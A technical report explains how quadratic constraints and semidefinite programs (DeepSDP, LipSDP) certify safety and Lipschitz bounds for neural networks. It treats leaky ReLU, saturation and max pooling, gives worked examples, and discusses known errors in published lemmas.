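# Quadratic constraints for leaky ReLU, max-pooling and saturation layers

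## How quadratic constraints verify a network, and the three operations

Verifying a neural network means proving that the trained network produces a safe output for every input in a given set. Testing cannot do this because the set usually contains infinitely many inputs. For an image classifier, the set might contain every picture that differs from a correctly labelled photograph by at most ε in each pixel, and the output is safe if the correct class keeps the highest score. For a network that steers a machine, the inputs are the machine's states, and the safe outputs are commands that keep it within its limits. If f is the network and X is the set of inputs, we must prove that f(X), the set of all outputs the network can produce from X, lies inside the safe set.

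A network alternates linear maps with simple nonlinear functions, so even when X is a box, f(X) is usually a nonconvex set that is very hard to compute. For networks whose only nonlinearity is the ReLU, max(0, x), integer programming and logic solvers can determine exactly whether f(X) is safe, but their running time can grow exponentially with the size of the network. The alternative is to compute a simpler set guaranteed to contain f(X) and check that this larger set is safe. Linear programming finds such sets quickly, but they are often loose. Semidefinite programming, which is convex optimization in which certain matrices must be positive semidefinite, takes longer but yields one of the tightest relaxations available, according to *Interior-Point Vanishing Problem in Semidefinite Relaxations for Neural Network Verification* (2025).

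### From a network to one matrix inequality

Fazlyab, Morari and Pappas (2019), in *Safety Verification and Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks via Quadratic Constraints*, reduced the verification question to a semidefinite program that they named DeepSDP. Their network has m hidden layers. It starts from x₀ = x, computes

xₖ₊₁ = φ(Wₖxₖ + bₖ) for k = 0, …, m − 1,

and ends with f(x) = Wₘxₘ + bₘ. After training, the matrices W and the vectors b are fixed numbers, so all the trouble comes from the nonlinear function φ.

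The first step is to delete φ and to keep only some inequalities that its input and output always satisfy. A ReLU with input x and output y satisfies y(x − y) ≥ 0, because either y = 0 or y = x and the product is zero in both cases. A quadratic constraint is an inequality of this kind, in the form

[x; y; 1]ᵀ Q [x; y; 1] ≥ 0,

where the semicolons stack the entries in a column and Q is a symmetric matrix. For 2y(x − y) ≥ 0 the rows of Q are (0, 1, 0), (1, −2, 0) and (0, 0, 0). The constant 1 at the bottom of the vector is an addition that Fazlyab and colleagues made to the form customary in control theory, and it makes room for linear inequalities such as y ≥ 0. Once φ is gone, y may be anything that the chosen inequalities permit. Whatever one proves about this looser object also holds for the real network, which is one of the cases it covers.

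Quadratic constraints also describe the inputs and the safety property. A box l ≤ x ≤ u becomes (x − l)(u − x) ≥ 0 in each coordinate, and ellipsoids, polytopes and zonotopes have quadratic descriptions too. A safety property such as cᵀf(x) ≤ d becomes the requirement that a quadratic expression with matrix S is not positive.

These inequalities involve different variables, so the next step rewrites all of them in terms of one long vector z = [x₀; x₁; …; xₘ; 1]. That is always possible, because every quantity Wₖxₖ + bₖ is linear in z. Three symmetric matrices of equal size result: M_in(P) for the input set, M_mid(Q) for the activations and M_out(S) for the safety property. DeepSDP searches for P and Q such that

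M_in(P) + M_mid(Q) + M_out(S) ⪯ 0,

where M ⪯ 0 means that zᵀMz ≤ 0 for every vector z. Here P and Q are weighted sums of all the constraints on offer, and the weights, or multipliers, are the unknowns. An inequality takes a nonnegative multiplier, an equation one of either sign. Since the multipliers enter linearly, the condition is a linear matrix inequality (LMI), which standard interior-point solvers can handle.

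A solution to the LMI proves that the network is safe for every input in X. For any such input, let z collect the signals it produces in the network. Multiplying the LMI by zᵀ on the left and z on the right gives an input term, an activation term and a safety term whose sum is at most zero. The input term is nonnegative because the input lies in X, and the activation term is nonnegative because the network's signals satisfy the activation constraints. The safety term is therefore at most zero, which is the property to be proved.

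This argument is an instance of the S-procedure, which derives one quadratic inequality from others. Let g₀, g₁, …, gᵣ be quadratic functions with matrices P₀, P₁, …, Pᵣ. To show that g₁ ≥ 0, …, gᵣ ≥ 0 imply g₀ ≥ 0, it is enough to find nonnegative multipliers τ₁, …, τᵣ with τ₁P₁ + … + τᵣPᵣ ⪯ P₀.

A network with a single ReLU is small enough to do by hand. Let x range over −1 ≤ x ≤ 1, let y = max(0, x), and suppose the property to prove is y ≤ 1. The input constraint is 1 − x² ≥ 0, the activation constraint is y(x − y) ≥ 0, and the safety term is 2(y − 1). Give the input constraint the multiplier 1 and the activation constraint the multiplier 2. Then

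(1 − x²) + 2y(x − y) + 2(y − 1) = −(x − y)² − (y − 1)²,

and the right-hand side is never positive, whatever x and y may be. As a matrix, the left-hand side has the rows (−1, 1, 0), (1, −2, 1) and (0, 1, −1), and it is negative semidefinite. That is a complete proof of y ≤ 1.

Now suppose the property is y ≥ 0, which also holds for a ReLU. With the same two constraints, the LMI has no solution. The pair x = −1, y = −1 satisfies both constraints with equality, so the first two terms are zero there whatever their multipliers, while the safety term −2y equals 2. The method therefore fails to verify a safe network. Adding y ≥ 0 to the activation constraints fixes this. An infeasible LMI shows only that these constraints, combined in this way, do not yield a proof, and is not evidence that the network is unsafe.

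Better constraints do not always fix the problem, because the S-procedure itself can lose information. Fazlyab, Morari and Pappas (2021) note in *An Introduction to Neural Network Analysis via Semidefinite Programming* that the existence of multipliers is necessary and sufficient when there is a single constraint (which must hold strictly at some point), but in general only sufficient when there are several. For example, let s₁, s₂ and s₃ each be 1 or −1, which the equations sᵢ² = 1 describe exactly. The sum s₁s₂ + s₁s₃ + s₂s₃ is 3 when all three agree and −1 otherwise, but the best lower bound that multipliers can prove is −3/2, which follows from (s₁ + s₂ + s₃)² ≥ 0.

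Khalife, Farhood and Garoche (2026), in *Quadratic Characterizations for Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks*, still use the DeepSDP inequality, and they point out that y ≥ 0, y ≥ x and y(x − y) ≥ 0 describe a single ReLU exactly. They attribute the remaining looseness in ReLU networks mainly to the program treating the units as independent of one another and to overly wide bounds on each unit's input.

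Those input bounds are computed before the semidefinite program runs, usually by interval arithmetic from layer to layer, which takes little computation. Each constraint then has to hold only for inputs within the bounds, so it can be tighter. For example, the graph of tanh lies between the lines y = 0 and y = x. If the input stays within [−2, 2], the line y = 0 can be replaced by y = 0.48x, since tanh(2)/2 ≈ 0.48, and the region between the lines shrinks by about half. A ReLU whose input is certain to be positive is the identity and needs no relaxation.

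The number d in the property cᵀf(x) ≤ d can also be an unknown. Minimizing d subject to the LMI gives a certified upper bound on cᵀf(x) over all of X, and repeating this for several directions c encloses the output set in a polytope. In their own tests on random ReLU networks, Fazlyab and colleagues got tighter bounds this way than with an earlier semidefinite relaxation. Verifying a ten-class classifier takes nine such minimizations per image, one for each class that might score higher than the correct one.

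### Sectors, slopes and increments

Control engineers used quadratic constraints before they were applied to neural networks. They often face a linear system in feedback with a nonlinear component about which they may know only that its graph lies between two straight lines. In 1949 Mark Aizerman conjectured that such a loop is stable if it is stable for every linear component between the same two lines. Counterexamples refuted the conjecture, but work on the problem led to sufficient conditions for stability. In *Certifying Incremental Quadratic Constraints for Neural Networks via Convex Optimization*, Hashemi, Ruths and Fazlyab (2020) trace the use of quadratic constraints in control through Zames in 1966, Yakubovich in 1992 and Megretski and Rantzer in 1997. In each case the engineer replaces the nonlinear component with the constraints it imposes on its input and output, as DeepSDP does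 with φ.

The region between two lines is a sector. A function y = φ(x) lies in the sector [a, b] if

(y − ax)(y − bx) ≤ 0 for every x.

The sector constraint (y − ax)(y − bx) ≤ 0 puts y between ax and bx when x > 0 and forces y = 0 when x = 0. A slope restriction to [a, b] requires the chord between any two points of the graph to have a slope between a and b. It has the same algebraic form, (Δy − aΔx)(Δy − bΔx) ≤ 0, where Δx is the difference between two inputs and Δy is the difference between the corresponding outputs.

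The two conditions are easy to confuse but not equivalent. Consider a function h that is 0 up to x = 1, rises linearly to (2, 2), and equals x from there on.

| x | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h(x) | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| h(x)/x | – | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| slope of the chord from the previous point | – | 0 | 2 | 1 |

The ratio h(x)/x is always in [0, 1], so h lies in the sector [0, 1]. But the chord from (1, 0) to (2, 2) has slope 2, and Δy(Δy − Δx) = 2(2 − 1) = 2 is positive, so h is not slope-restricted to [0, 1]. A function can also be slope-restricted without being sector-bounded. All chords of max(0, x) + 1 have slopes between 0 and 1, but the function equals 1 at x = 0, where any function in a sector must equal 0. The sigmoid equals 1/2 at zero, so Fazlyab and colleagues list it as slope-restricted but not sector-bounded. A slope-restricted function that passes through the origin does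 lie in the corresponding sector, because the segment from the origin to any other point on its graph is a chord.

An incremental constraint is any quadratic inequality in the differences,

[Δx; Δy]ᵀ Q [Δx; Δy] ≥ 0.

Slope restriction is one example, with rows (−2ab, a + b) and (a + b, −2) in Q. Another is the bound |Δy| ≤ L|Δx|, with rows (L², 0) and (0, −1). The smallest such L is the function's Lipschitz constant, which measures how much the output can change per unit change in the input. The function h has Lipschitz constant 2. The absolute value |x| satisfies the bound with L = 1 but violates the slope restriction to [0, 1], because its chords over negative x have slope −1.

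The choice of condition depends on what one wants to prove. A sector condition compares each point only with the origin, so it cannot limit how far apart two outputs move when neither input is zero. A Lipschitz bound on a whole network requires incremental constraints in every layer, and these combine in an LMI of the same kind as before. This LMI is slightly simpler because subtracting one run of the network from another cancels the vectors b.

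Papers differ in how they define "sector-bounded". *Chordal Sparsity for SDP-based Neural Network Verification* (Xue, Lindemann and Alur, 2022) defines it by the condition on chords, which this report calls a slope restriction. The difference is harmless for a function like ReLU, which satisfies both conditions with the same numbers, but treating the two conditions as equivalent for h would be an error.

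### Leaky ReLU, saturation and max pooling

The leaky ReLU returns x when x ≥ 0 and αx when x < 0, where the leak slope α is a small number between 0 and 1. It replaces the ReLU in hidden layers and, unlike the ReLU, lets a fraction of each negative signal through.

Saturation clips a signal to the interval [−ū, ū], so sat(u) equals u when |u| ≤ ū and the nearer limit otherwise. It is the standard model of a physical limit on an actuator. Khalife and colleagues, for example, analyse a car's active suspension whose control force cannot exceed 100 newtons. Saturation can also be applied after a network, as when Fazlyab and colleagues clip a neural controller's output to the permitted range of commands. The dead zone, dz(u) = u − sat(u), is the part of the signal that clipping removes. It is zero when the signal is within the limits and equals the excess otherwise. Since sat(u) = u − dz(u),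 an engineer can treat a saturated loop as a linear loop with a disturbance that appears only when the command exceeds the limits. Some papers define the dead zone with the opposite sign.

With α = 0.1 and ū = 1 the values at five points are these:

| Input | −2 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaky ReLU | −0.2 | −0.05 | 0 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Saturation | −1 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Dead zone | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

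Unlike these functions, which each take one number and return one number, max pooling takes several numbers and returns the largest. It is used in convolutional networks, the usual architecture for images, where it typically follows a convolution and an activation function and reduces the resolution of the signal. The layer slides a window over each channel of its input and returns the largest entry at each position. With non-overlapping windows of two entries, it turns the signal (1, 3, −2, 0) into (3, 0). Pauli, Gramlich and Allgöwer (2024), in *Lipschitz constant estimation for general neural network architectures using control tools*, define the layer generally with two parameters, the size of the window and the stride, which is how far the window moves at each step. The two are equal in most networks, but in some, such as the image classifier AlexNet, the window is larger than the stride,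 so neighbouring windows share entries.

No scalar sector can describe max pooling. For a window with entries u₁ = 0 and u₂ = 1, the output is y = 1. A sector condition between u₁ and y would require (y − au₁)(y − bu₁) ≤ 0, which becomes y² ≤ 0 when u₁ = 0. The true output violates this for every a and b, because u₁ alone does not determine y or even bound it from above. A valid constraint must involve all the entries of the window together.

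DeepSDP covers networks in which the activation function φ acts coordinate by coordinate, although its abstract describes a framework for "general activation functions". Each entry of φ's output depends only on the same entry of its input. Leaky ReLU fits this model and is among the paper's examples. Saturation also fits, since it is a scalar function. Max pooling does not fit, and the paper has no constraint for it. Fazlyab and colleagues note in their conclusion that they considered only fully connected networks and leave other architectures to future work, and their 2021 tutorial repeats the point. One could turn pooling into additional ReLU layers by writing a maximum of two numbers as max(u₁, u₂) = u₂ + max(0, u₁ − u₂), which would make the program larger, but the paper does not pursue this for pooling.

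In 2022, Pauli, Gramlich and Allgöwer introduced dedicated incremental quadratic constraints for maximum and average pooling in *Lipschitz constant estimation for 1D convolutional neural networks*. They observed that the Lipschitz program published by Fazlyab and others in 2019 could handle average pooling, which is linear, as a fully connected layer, but could not handle max pooling. Their 2024 paper extended the approach to images and higher-dimensional signals. Both papers use the pooling constraints to bound Lipschitz constants, which limit how far apart two outputs can be relative to the distance between their inputs. DeepSDP bounds where the outputs lie for a given set of inputs, so it needs constraints on the values themselves.

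## Leaky ReLU as a function in the sector [α, 1]

The output y of a leaky ReLU is either x or αx, so one of the two factors y − x and y − αx is always zero. It follows that

(y − αx)(y − x) ≤ 0

for every input. The product is in fact always equal to zero, and an exact description makes use of that, but the sector constraint keeps only the inequality. Expanding gives y² − (1 + α)xy + αx² ≤ 0. Multiplying by −2λ, for any λ ≥ 0, puts this into the standard form

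λ [x; y]ᵀ M [x; y] ≥ 0,

where M has the rows (−2α, 1 + α) and (1 + α, −2), and λ is the multiplier. In DeepSDP, M gets a third row and column of zeros to match the constant 1 in the vector.

In Proposition 2(d) of the DeepSDP paper, Fazlyab and colleagues state that leaky ReLU with any positive slope a on the negative side is both sector-bounded and slope-restricted in [min(a, 1), max(a, 1)]. This interval is [0.1, 1] for a = 0.1 and [1, 2] for a = 2, since in the second case the negative half of the graph is steeper. The same matrix M, with a in place of α, works in both cases because swapping the two lines does not change the product.

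The slope restriction is easy to check. A chord between two points on the same side of zero has slope 1 or α. If x₁ < 0 < x₂, the slope is

(x₂ − αx₁)/(x₂ − x₁) = (x₂ · 1 + |x₁| · α)/(x₂ + |x₁|),

a weighted average of 1 and α. The incremental constraint is therefore (Δy − αΔx)(Δy − Δx) ≤ 0, with the same matrix M.

For a single unit, the pairs (Δx, Δy) that satisfy the incremental constraint are exactly the pairs that a leaky ReLU can produce. To see this, fix a difference d > 0 between two inputs and place them at −t and d − t, with t between 0 and d. The chord has slope 1 − (1 − α)t/d, which falls from 1 to α as t goes from 0 to d, so every slope in [α, 1] occurs. If a Lipschitz analysis has no information about where the two inputs lie, no other constraint can describe the differences at one unit more tightly, which is the best argument for the simple inequality.

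A leaky ReLU also satisfies the ReLU's constraint, with slopes in [0, 1], so one could ignore the leak altogether. That never gives a better bound. The identity

(1 − α) Δy(Δx − Δy) = (Δy − αΔx)(Δx − Δy) + α(Δx − Δy)²

shows how to convert any proof that uses [0, 1] into one that uses [α, 1]: divide each multiplier by 1 − α. The weighted sum that has to be nonpositive then changes only by losing a nonnegative square, so it stays nonpositive. Nor does the extra information make the program larger, since there is one multiplier per unit either way.

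### The condition for a whole layer

To bound the Lipschitz constant of a network, Pauli and colleagues, in their 2024 paper, measure the difference between two runs with a quadratic form at each layer. Let Δu be the difference entering an activation layer and Δy the difference leaving it, and let X₋ and X be positive definite matrices. The aim is to show that

Δuᵀ X₋ Δu ≥ Δyᵀ X Δy.

If this holds at every layer, with γ²I as the matrix at the network's input and I at its output, combining the inequalities shows that the squared length of the output difference is at most γ² times that of the input difference. So γ is a Lipschitz bound for the network.

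For a layer of leaky ReLUs, give each unit i its own multiplier λᵢ ≥ 0 and put these numbers on the diagonal of a matrix Λ. Adding up the units' incremental constraints gives

−2α Δuᵀ Λ Δu + 2(1 + α) Δuᵀ Λ Δy − 2 Δyᵀ Λ Δy ≥ 0.

It is enough that Δuᵀ X₋ Δu − Δyᵀ X Δy is at least as large as the left-hand side for all vectors Δu and Δy. Moving everything to one side turns this into the linear matrix inequality

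[ X₋ + 2αΛ, −(1 + α)Λ ; −(1 + α)Λ, 2Λ − X ] ⪰ 0,

where the semicolon separates the two block rows. At α = 0 the rows become (X₋, −Λ) and (−Λ, 2Λ − X), which is the condition Pauli and colleagues published for activations with slopes in [0, 1]. If a weight matrix W comes just before the activation, so that Δu = WΔv, the top left block becomes X₋ + 2αWᵀΛW and the top right block −(1 + α)WᵀΛ.

For a layer with one unit, with X = 1, λ = 1/(1 − α) and X₋ = 1, the matrix is (1 + α)/(1 − α) times the matrix with rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1), which is positive semidefinite. The certified Lipschitz constant is 1, the correct value, because the leaky ReLU has slope 1 for positive inputs. The [0, 1] condition also gives 1 here. Knowing the leak slope can improve the bound only when the signals of several units combine.

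### Why Λ must be diagonal

The matrix Λ could have off-diagonal entries if the constraints also linked different units. Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks*, introduced the semidefinite program LipSDP with such multipliers. Their Lemma 1 allowed Λ to be any sum of a nonnegative diagonal matrix and terms λᵢⱼ(eᵢ − eⱼ)(eᵢ − eⱼ)ᵀ with λᵢⱼ ≥ 0, where eᵢ is the i-th unit vector. Each of these terms requires the slope restriction to hold between the increments of units i and j:

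α ≤ (Δyᵢ − Δyⱼ)/(Δuᵢ − Δuⱼ) ≤ 1.

The lemma is false. *Training robust neural networks using Lipschitz bounds* (Pauli, Koch and colleagues, 2020) gives a counterexample with two ReLUs, whose inputs are (0, 1) in one run and (−1.5, 0) in the other.

| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 1 minus unit 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input difference | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| ReLU output difference | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Leaky ReLU output difference, α = 0.1 | 0.15 | 1 | −0.85 |

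For the ReLU, the quotient is −1/0.5 = −2, which is outside [0, 1]. The quadratic form would be nonnegative if the lemma held, but it equals −3. (Pauli and colleagues print −2, which is also negative.) The lemma also fails for the leaky ReLU. With α = 0.1, the quotient is −1.7 and the form equals −2.43.

The proof takes an argument that holds for values within a single run and wrongly applies it to increments. In a single run, two units apply the same function to two inputs, so the points (uᵢ, yᵢ) and (uⱼ, yⱼ) lie on one graph and the chord between them has an admissible slope. DeepSDP can use that constraint. LipSDP needs a constraint on increments, and Revay, Wang and Manchester (2020), in *Lipschitz-Bounded Equilibrium Networks*, explain why the argument does not carry over. The increment σ(uᵢ + Δuᵢ) − σ(uᵢ), as a function of Δuᵢ, depends on the starting point uᵢ. Two units usually start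 from different points, so their increments follow different functions, even though the activation is the same.

The consequences for the bound can be drastic. Pauli, Koch and colleagues built a network with two tanh units that computes

tanh(x + 1) + tanh(1 − x) − 0.5,

which stays within 0.0843 of the cosine on [−π/2, π/2]. Its slope at x = 1 is about −0.93. In LipSDP's notation, the weights are W₀ = (−1, −1), as a column, and W₁ = (−1, 1), as a row. Now choose Λ = (e₁ − e₂)(e₁ − e₂)ᵀ, which has the rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both hidden units have the same input weight, so ΛW₀ = 0, and every term that contains W₀ disappears from the LMI. Because W₁ᵀW₁ = Λ, what remains of the hidden block is 2Λ − Λ = Λ, which is positive semidefinite. The program then accepts any positive number, however small, as a bound on the Lipschitz constant. The leak slope has dropped out as well, so the same thing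 happens with leaky ReLUs. With α = 0.1 and the same weights, the network has slope −0.9 throughout −1 < x < 1.

The remedy is to keep Λ diagonal, as Pauli, Koch and colleagues did in their corrected theorem. Each entry then multiplies the slope restriction of one unit, which is valid for any starting points. The original LipSDP paper already contained this version under the name LipSDP-Neuron. Its comparisons with rival methods used LipSDP-Neuron and a coarser variant with a single multiplier per layer, so they remain valid after the correction. The paper also notes that the version with all the links came close to a simple lower bound, but this is not evidence of tightness because that version's output may not be an upper bound.

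Fazlyab, who is LipSDP's first author, Entesari and colleagues restate the theorem with a diagonal matrix in *Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization* (2023). *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (2025) does the same for general slope bounds, citing the counterexamples as the reason. The error persists in the review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), which still cites the original Lemma 1 for its set of multipliers. Even with the restriction to diagonal matrices, LipSDP gives the least conservative bounds among methods with polynomial-time guarantees, according to *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025).

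### What a positive lower slope adds

The sector [α, 1] places y between αx and x, so y has the same sign as x and |y| ≥ α|x|. This excludes the zero function, which lies in the sector [0, 1]. A program that uses [0, 1] must therefore allow for the possibility that a unit always outputs zero.

The incremental version is stronger and implies ΔyΔx ≥ α(Δx)², which Fazlyab and colleagues call strong monotonicity with parameter α in the LipSDP paper. Different inputs therefore give different outputs, so the function is invertible. For the leaky ReLU, the inverse returns y when y ≥ 0 and y/α when y < 0. The inverse has slopes in [1, 1/α], so with α = 0.1 an output difference of 0.01 can come from an input difference of at most 0.1. A ReLU has no such bound because it sends all negative inputs to zero.

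To adjust the weights and the Lipschitz bound together during training, Pauli, Koch and colleagues needed a condition that is convex in the weights. For α > 0, the [α, 1] condition contains the term 2αW₀ᵀΛW₀, which is quadratic in W₀ and has the wrong sign for convexity. They therefore trained with α = 0, which is valid but looser for a leaky ReLU. Once the weights are fixed, the [α, 1] condition is again an LMI in the multipliers and the bound.

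### A network with two units

How much the lower slope can help is visible in the network

f(x) = σ(x) + σ(−x),

where σ is the leaky ReLU with α = 0.1. For x ≥ 0 the first unit gives x and the second −0.1x, so f(x) = 0.9x. For x < 0 the first gives 0.1x and the second −x, so f(x) = −0.9x. Hence f(x) = 0.9|x|, and the true Lipschitz constant is 0.9.

The crudest standard bound is the product of the spectral norms (largest singular values) of the weight matrices. It assumes only that each activation has Lipschitz constant 1. Here the input weights are (1, −1) and the output weights are (1, 1). Each has norm √2, so the bound is √2 · √2 = 2.

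For the semidefinite bound, let d be the difference between two inputs, and let p and q be the resulting differences in σ(x) and σ(−x). The second unit's input changes by −d. With both multipliers equal to 1, the two incremental constraints are

−2αd² + 2(1 + α)dp − 2p² ≥ 0,

−2αd² − 2(1 + α)dq − 2q² ≥ 0.

The output changes by p + q, so the program has to show that (p + q)² − ρd² is never positive, and √ρ will be the Lipschitz bound. Adding the left-hand sides of the constraints to this expression gives

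(p + q)² − ρd² − 4αd² + 2(1 + α)d(p − q) − 2p² − 2q²
= −(p − q)² + 2(1 + α)d(p − q) − (4α + ρ)d²
= −(p − q − (1 + α)d)² + ((1 + α)² − 4α − ρ)d².

Since (1 + α)² − 4α = (1 − α)², the sum is nonpositive for all d, p and q exactly when ρ ≥ (1 − α)². For α = 0.1, the smallest admissible ρ is 0.81, and the bound equals the true value, 1 − α = 0.9.

For the [0, 1] constraint, the same calculation with α = 0 gives ρ = 1 and a bound of 1. Other multipliers cannot improve this bound, because the constraint allows p = d and q = 0, in which case the output changes by d.

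Each of the three numbers is the best that its assumption allows, because some function satisfies the assumption and attains the bound when it takes the place of σ:

| What the method assumes about σ | Bound | Function that attains it | f(x) for that function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slopes in [−1, 1] | 2 | absolute value | 2\|x\| |
| Slopes in [0, 1] | 1 | ReLU | \|x\| |
| Slopes in [0.1, 1] | 0.9 | leaky ReLU | 0.9\|x\| |

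Fazlyab and colleagues point out in the 2023 paper that the product of norms does not use the fact that activations are increasing. They give a closed-form bound that does, without a semidefinite program, by splitting the activation into a straight line with the middle slope (1 + α)/2 and a remainder with Lipschitz constant (1 − α)/2. For the leaky ReLU with α = 0.1, the split is σ(x) = 0.55x + 0.45|x|. In the network f, the two straight parts cancel, so the bound is 0.45 · √2 · √2 = 0.9. This method is generally less accurate than LipSDP but can handle much larger networks.

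Knowing the leak slope lowers the bound by only 10 per cent here, and would lower it by 1 per cent with α = 0.01, but the improvement can accumulate with depth. Ten copies of f in sequence compute 0.9¹⁰|x| ≈ 0.35|x|, and multiplying their certified bounds gives the same 0.35. The [0, 1] constraint cannot certify a bound below 1 for this chain, because ReLU also satisfies that constraint and the corresponding ReLU network computes |x|.

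Leaky ReLU networks do not necessarily have smaller Lipschitz constants in practice. In the LipSDP paper, Fazlyab and colleagues trained networks with three hidden layers on MNIST until they reached 97 per cent test accuracy. The leaky ReLU networks had larger Lipschitz constants than ReLU networks of the same architecture. However, the trained weights also differed between the two activations, so the experiment does not compare the [α, 1] and [0, 1] constraints on a fixed network.

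### Other functions between the two lines

The sector constraint holds for every function whose graph lies between y = αx and y = x. For α = 0.1, these functions include the identity, the line y = 0.55x, and a reversed leaky ReLU with slope α for positive inputs and slope 1 for negative ones. A proof based only on the sector constraint has to be valid for every function in the sector.

The sector constraint can give loose output bounds even for a single leaky ReLU. If −1 ≤ x ≤ 1 and α = 0.1, the leaky ReLU returns values between −0.1 and 1. The sector constraint also permits x = −1 and y = −1, so it cannot prove a lower bound above −1. These input bounds do not narrow the sector, because x can have either sign.

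For Lipschitz bounds, the loss appears once units combine, although the differences at each single unit are described exactly. Change one sign in the example and consider

g(x) = σ(x) − σ(−x).

For leaky ReLU σ with α = 0.1, the function g(x) = σ(x) − σ(−x) equals x + 0.1x when x ≥ 0 and 0.1x + x when x < 0, so g(x) = 1.1x everywhere and its true Lipschitz constant is 1.1. If σ were the identity, g(x) would be 2x. The identity has slope 1, which the sector [0.1, 1] allows, so no choice of multipliers can bring the bound below 2, which is also the product of the weight norms.

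## Leaky ReLU described exactly

Every point on the graph of a leaky ReLU lies on one of the two lines that bound its sector, so

(y − αx)(y − x) = 0.

The equation alone describes both lines, but the graph contains only half of each. The linear inequalities y ≥ x and y ≥ αx remove the other halves.

Together the three conditions hold exactly when y is the leaky ReLU of x. For 0 < α < 1, the leaky ReLU is y = max(αx, x), which satisfies all three. Conversely, if the conditions hold, the equation implies that y = x or y = αx. If x > 0, then αx < x, so y ≥ x rules out αx and y must be x. If x < 0, then x < αx, so y ≥ αx rules out x and y must be αx. If x = 0, both options give y = 0.

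Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang used this encoding for the ReLU in *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples* (2018), and Fazlyab and colleagues extended it to max(αx, βx) in DeepSDP. The encoding excludes the other functions in the sector, so each input has only one admissible output. An inexact description allows several, as *Contributions to Semialgebraic-Set-Based Stability Verification of Dynamical Systems with Neural-Network-Based Controllers* (2025) points out. When the description is exact, a control loop is stable if and only if its polynomial model is, according to *Stability and performance verification of dynamical systems controlled by neural networks* (2021). That result covers leaky ReLU and saturation but not tanh or the sigmoid, because no finite set of polynomial equations and inequalities can describe their graphs.

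### What the equality adds

As with the ReLU, the description of a single unit stays exact if the equality (y − αx)(y − x) = 0 is relaxed to the sector constraint (y − αx)(y − x) ≤ 0. The linear inequalities y ≥ x and y ≥ αx already make the product nonnegative, so it must be zero. The equality can still help a proof, because the S-procedure adds constraints with constant weights and never multiplies one by another. It therefore cannot derive (y − αx)(y − x) ≥ 0 from the two linear inequalities. Using the equality makes this inequality available, since an equality's multiplier may take either sign.

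An example for α = 0.1 starts from the identity

(y − 0.1x)(y − x) = (y − 0.55x)² − (0.45x)².

The sector constraint says that |y − 0.55x| is at most 0.45|x|, and the equality says that it is equal to 0.45|x|. Suppose we want to prove that y stays at least 0.45 away from 0.55x whenever |x| ≥ 1. The input constraint is x² − 1 ≥ 0, and the safety term is 0.45² − (y − 0.55x)². With weight 0.45² on the input constraint and weight 1 on the equality, the sum is

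0.45²(x² − 1) + (y − 0.1x)(y − x) + 0.45² − (y − 0.55x)² = 0,

which completes the proof. The equality enters here with the sign opposite to the one that the sector constraint allows.

If we replace the equality with the sector constraint, no multipliers work, even with both linear inequalities. With weights a ≥ 0 on the input constraint and λ ≥ 0 on the sector constraint, the sum along the line y = 0.55x equals 0.45² − a at x = 0, so a must be positive. But then the coefficient of x² along this line, a + 0.45²λ, is also positive, so the sum exceeds zero for large x.

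For the usual linear property cᵀf(x) ≤ d, leaving the sign of λᵢ free often gains nothing. If no constraints link the units, the diagonal entry for yᵢ in the last hidden layer is −2λᵢ. The matrix must be negative semidefinite, so this entry cannot be positive, and λᵢ ≥ 0 even if we don't require it. In a ReLU network, the same argument applies to every hidden layer unless further constraints bound the hidden outputs. In a leaky ReLU network, the next layer's constraints also contribute negative multiples of yᵢ² when their multipliers are positive, so λᵢ can be negative in hidden layers before the last.

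### The matrices in DeepSDP

Lemma 3 of the DeepSDP paper covers y = max(αx, βx) with α < β. The leaky ReLU is the case β = 1. To derive its matrix, multiply the equality by −2λ, the inequality y − βx ≥ 0 by 2ν and the inequality y − αx ≥ 0 by 2η, where λ is any real number and ν and η are nonnegative. The sum is

−2λ(y − αx)(y − βx) + 2ν(y − βx) + 2η(y − αx) ≥ 0,

and its matrix is:

| | x | y | 1 |
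|---|---|---|---|
| **x** | −2αβλ | (α + β)λ | −βν − αη |
| **y** | (α + β)λ | −2λ | ν + η |
| **1** | −βν − αη | ν + η | 0 |

For a whole layer, λ becomes the diagonal matrix diag(λ). Fazlyab and colleagues add a matrix T for the slope restrictions between pairs of units within one run. The blocks become −2αβ(diag(λ) + T), (α + β)(diag(λ) + T) and −2(diag(λ) + T) (Lemma 3).

The proof of the lemma, however, prints 0 in place of −2αβλ. This makes no difference for a ReLU, because α = 0, and the ReLU constraint that *A Unified View of SDP-based Neural Network Verification through Completely Positive Programming* (2022) takes from DeepSDP correctly has a zero block in this position. For a leaky ReLU, omitting the entry makes the quadratic part equal 2αλx² at every true pair, where it should be zero. The constraint is then valid but looser than necessary if λ > 0, and false if λ < 0. For example,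 the quadratic part is −0.2 when α = 0.1, λ = −1 and x = y = 1. A program built from the printed proof could therefore certify an unsafe network. Restricting λ to nonnegative values would prevent this, but *Probabilistic Verification and Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks via Semidefinite Programming* (2019), an earlier ReLU version, already allows any real λ.

### Units whose sign is known

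If bounds l ≤ x ≤ u show that a unit's input cannot change sign, the leaky ReLU is linear on that interval. It returns x when l ≥ 0 and αx when u ≤ 0. Lemma 4 builds this into the constraint by giving each unit its own slopes (αᵢ, βᵢ): (β, β) if the unit is always active, (α, α) if it is always inactive, and (α, β) otherwise. For an active unit, the equality becomes (y − βx)² = 0, and since y = βx also holds, ν may take either sign. For an inactive unit, η may take either sign because y = αx. The link between two active units or two inactive ones also holds with equality, so its multiplier may take either sign too.

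In the derivation above, each unit's y² entry does not depend on its slopes. The three blocks for a layer are therefore

Q₁₁ = −2 diag(αᵢβᵢλᵢ) − 2αβT,

Q₁₂ = diag((αᵢ + βᵢ)λᵢ) + (α + β)T,

Q₂₂ = −2 diag(λ) − 2T.

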